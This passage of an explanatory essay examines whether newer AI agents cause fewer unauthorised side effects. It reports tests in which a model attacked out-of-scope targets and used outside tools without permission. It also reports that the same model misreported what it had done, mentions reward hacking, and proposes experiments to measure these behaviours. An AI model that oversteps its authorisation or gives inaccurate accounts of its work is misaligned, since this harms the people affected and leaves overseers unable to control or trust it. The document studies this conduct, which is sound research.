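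Britain's AI Security Institute got the opposite result in simulated cybersecurity tests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed attacks on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still older GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the models may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation. The figures count only completed attacks, so an older model might have scored lower because it was less skilled, like the small models on the desktop tasks.

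At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also less accurate in telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but sometimes used outside tools and services without asking, even where that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. The press reports give no rates, so the size of the decline can't be determined from them.

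No public evidence shows that a goal-only reward caused either the GitHub post or the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's post does not describe the reward it used for the long-horizon model, and that model also had two conflicting sets of instructions. OpenAI had not yet found the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems when it shelved the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. That plan suggests OpenAI thinks better rewards can help, but they could also correct a fault that the original reward did not cause.

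### Comparing generations at equal success

To settle the question, researchers would need side-effect rates for several generations of one developer's models at equal task success rates. SABench compares models with nearly equal success rates, but they come from different developers and are roughly the same age. OpenAI has compared successive generations of its models but hasn't published their side-effect rates at equal success rates.

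Researchers could give each generation of models the same tools, safeguards and lists of authorised changes, and run every task many times. They would compare the models first on tasks that all of them nearly always complete, and then on tasks matched for difficulty, such as those that each model completes about half the time. The matched tasks would be longer and harder for the newer models. Researchers should count attempted unauthorised changes separately from completed ones, so that an agent that tries to make such changes and fails isn't mistaken for one that avoids them.

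If newer models caused fewer side effects in both comparisons, greater capability would probably be helping, although better safety training could produce the same result. If they improved only on the shared tasks, side effects would have moved to harder work, as *EvilGenie* suggests may have happened with cheating. People mostly use new models for work that older ones couldn't do, so the total number of side effects might not fall.

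Only a developer could test the reward's role. It could train two sets of models in several sizes, rewarding both for finished tasks but penalising only one for unauthorised changes. If the difference between the sets grew with model size, as the results of Pan and colleagues suggest it might, leaving out the penalty would become a more serious mistake with every generation.
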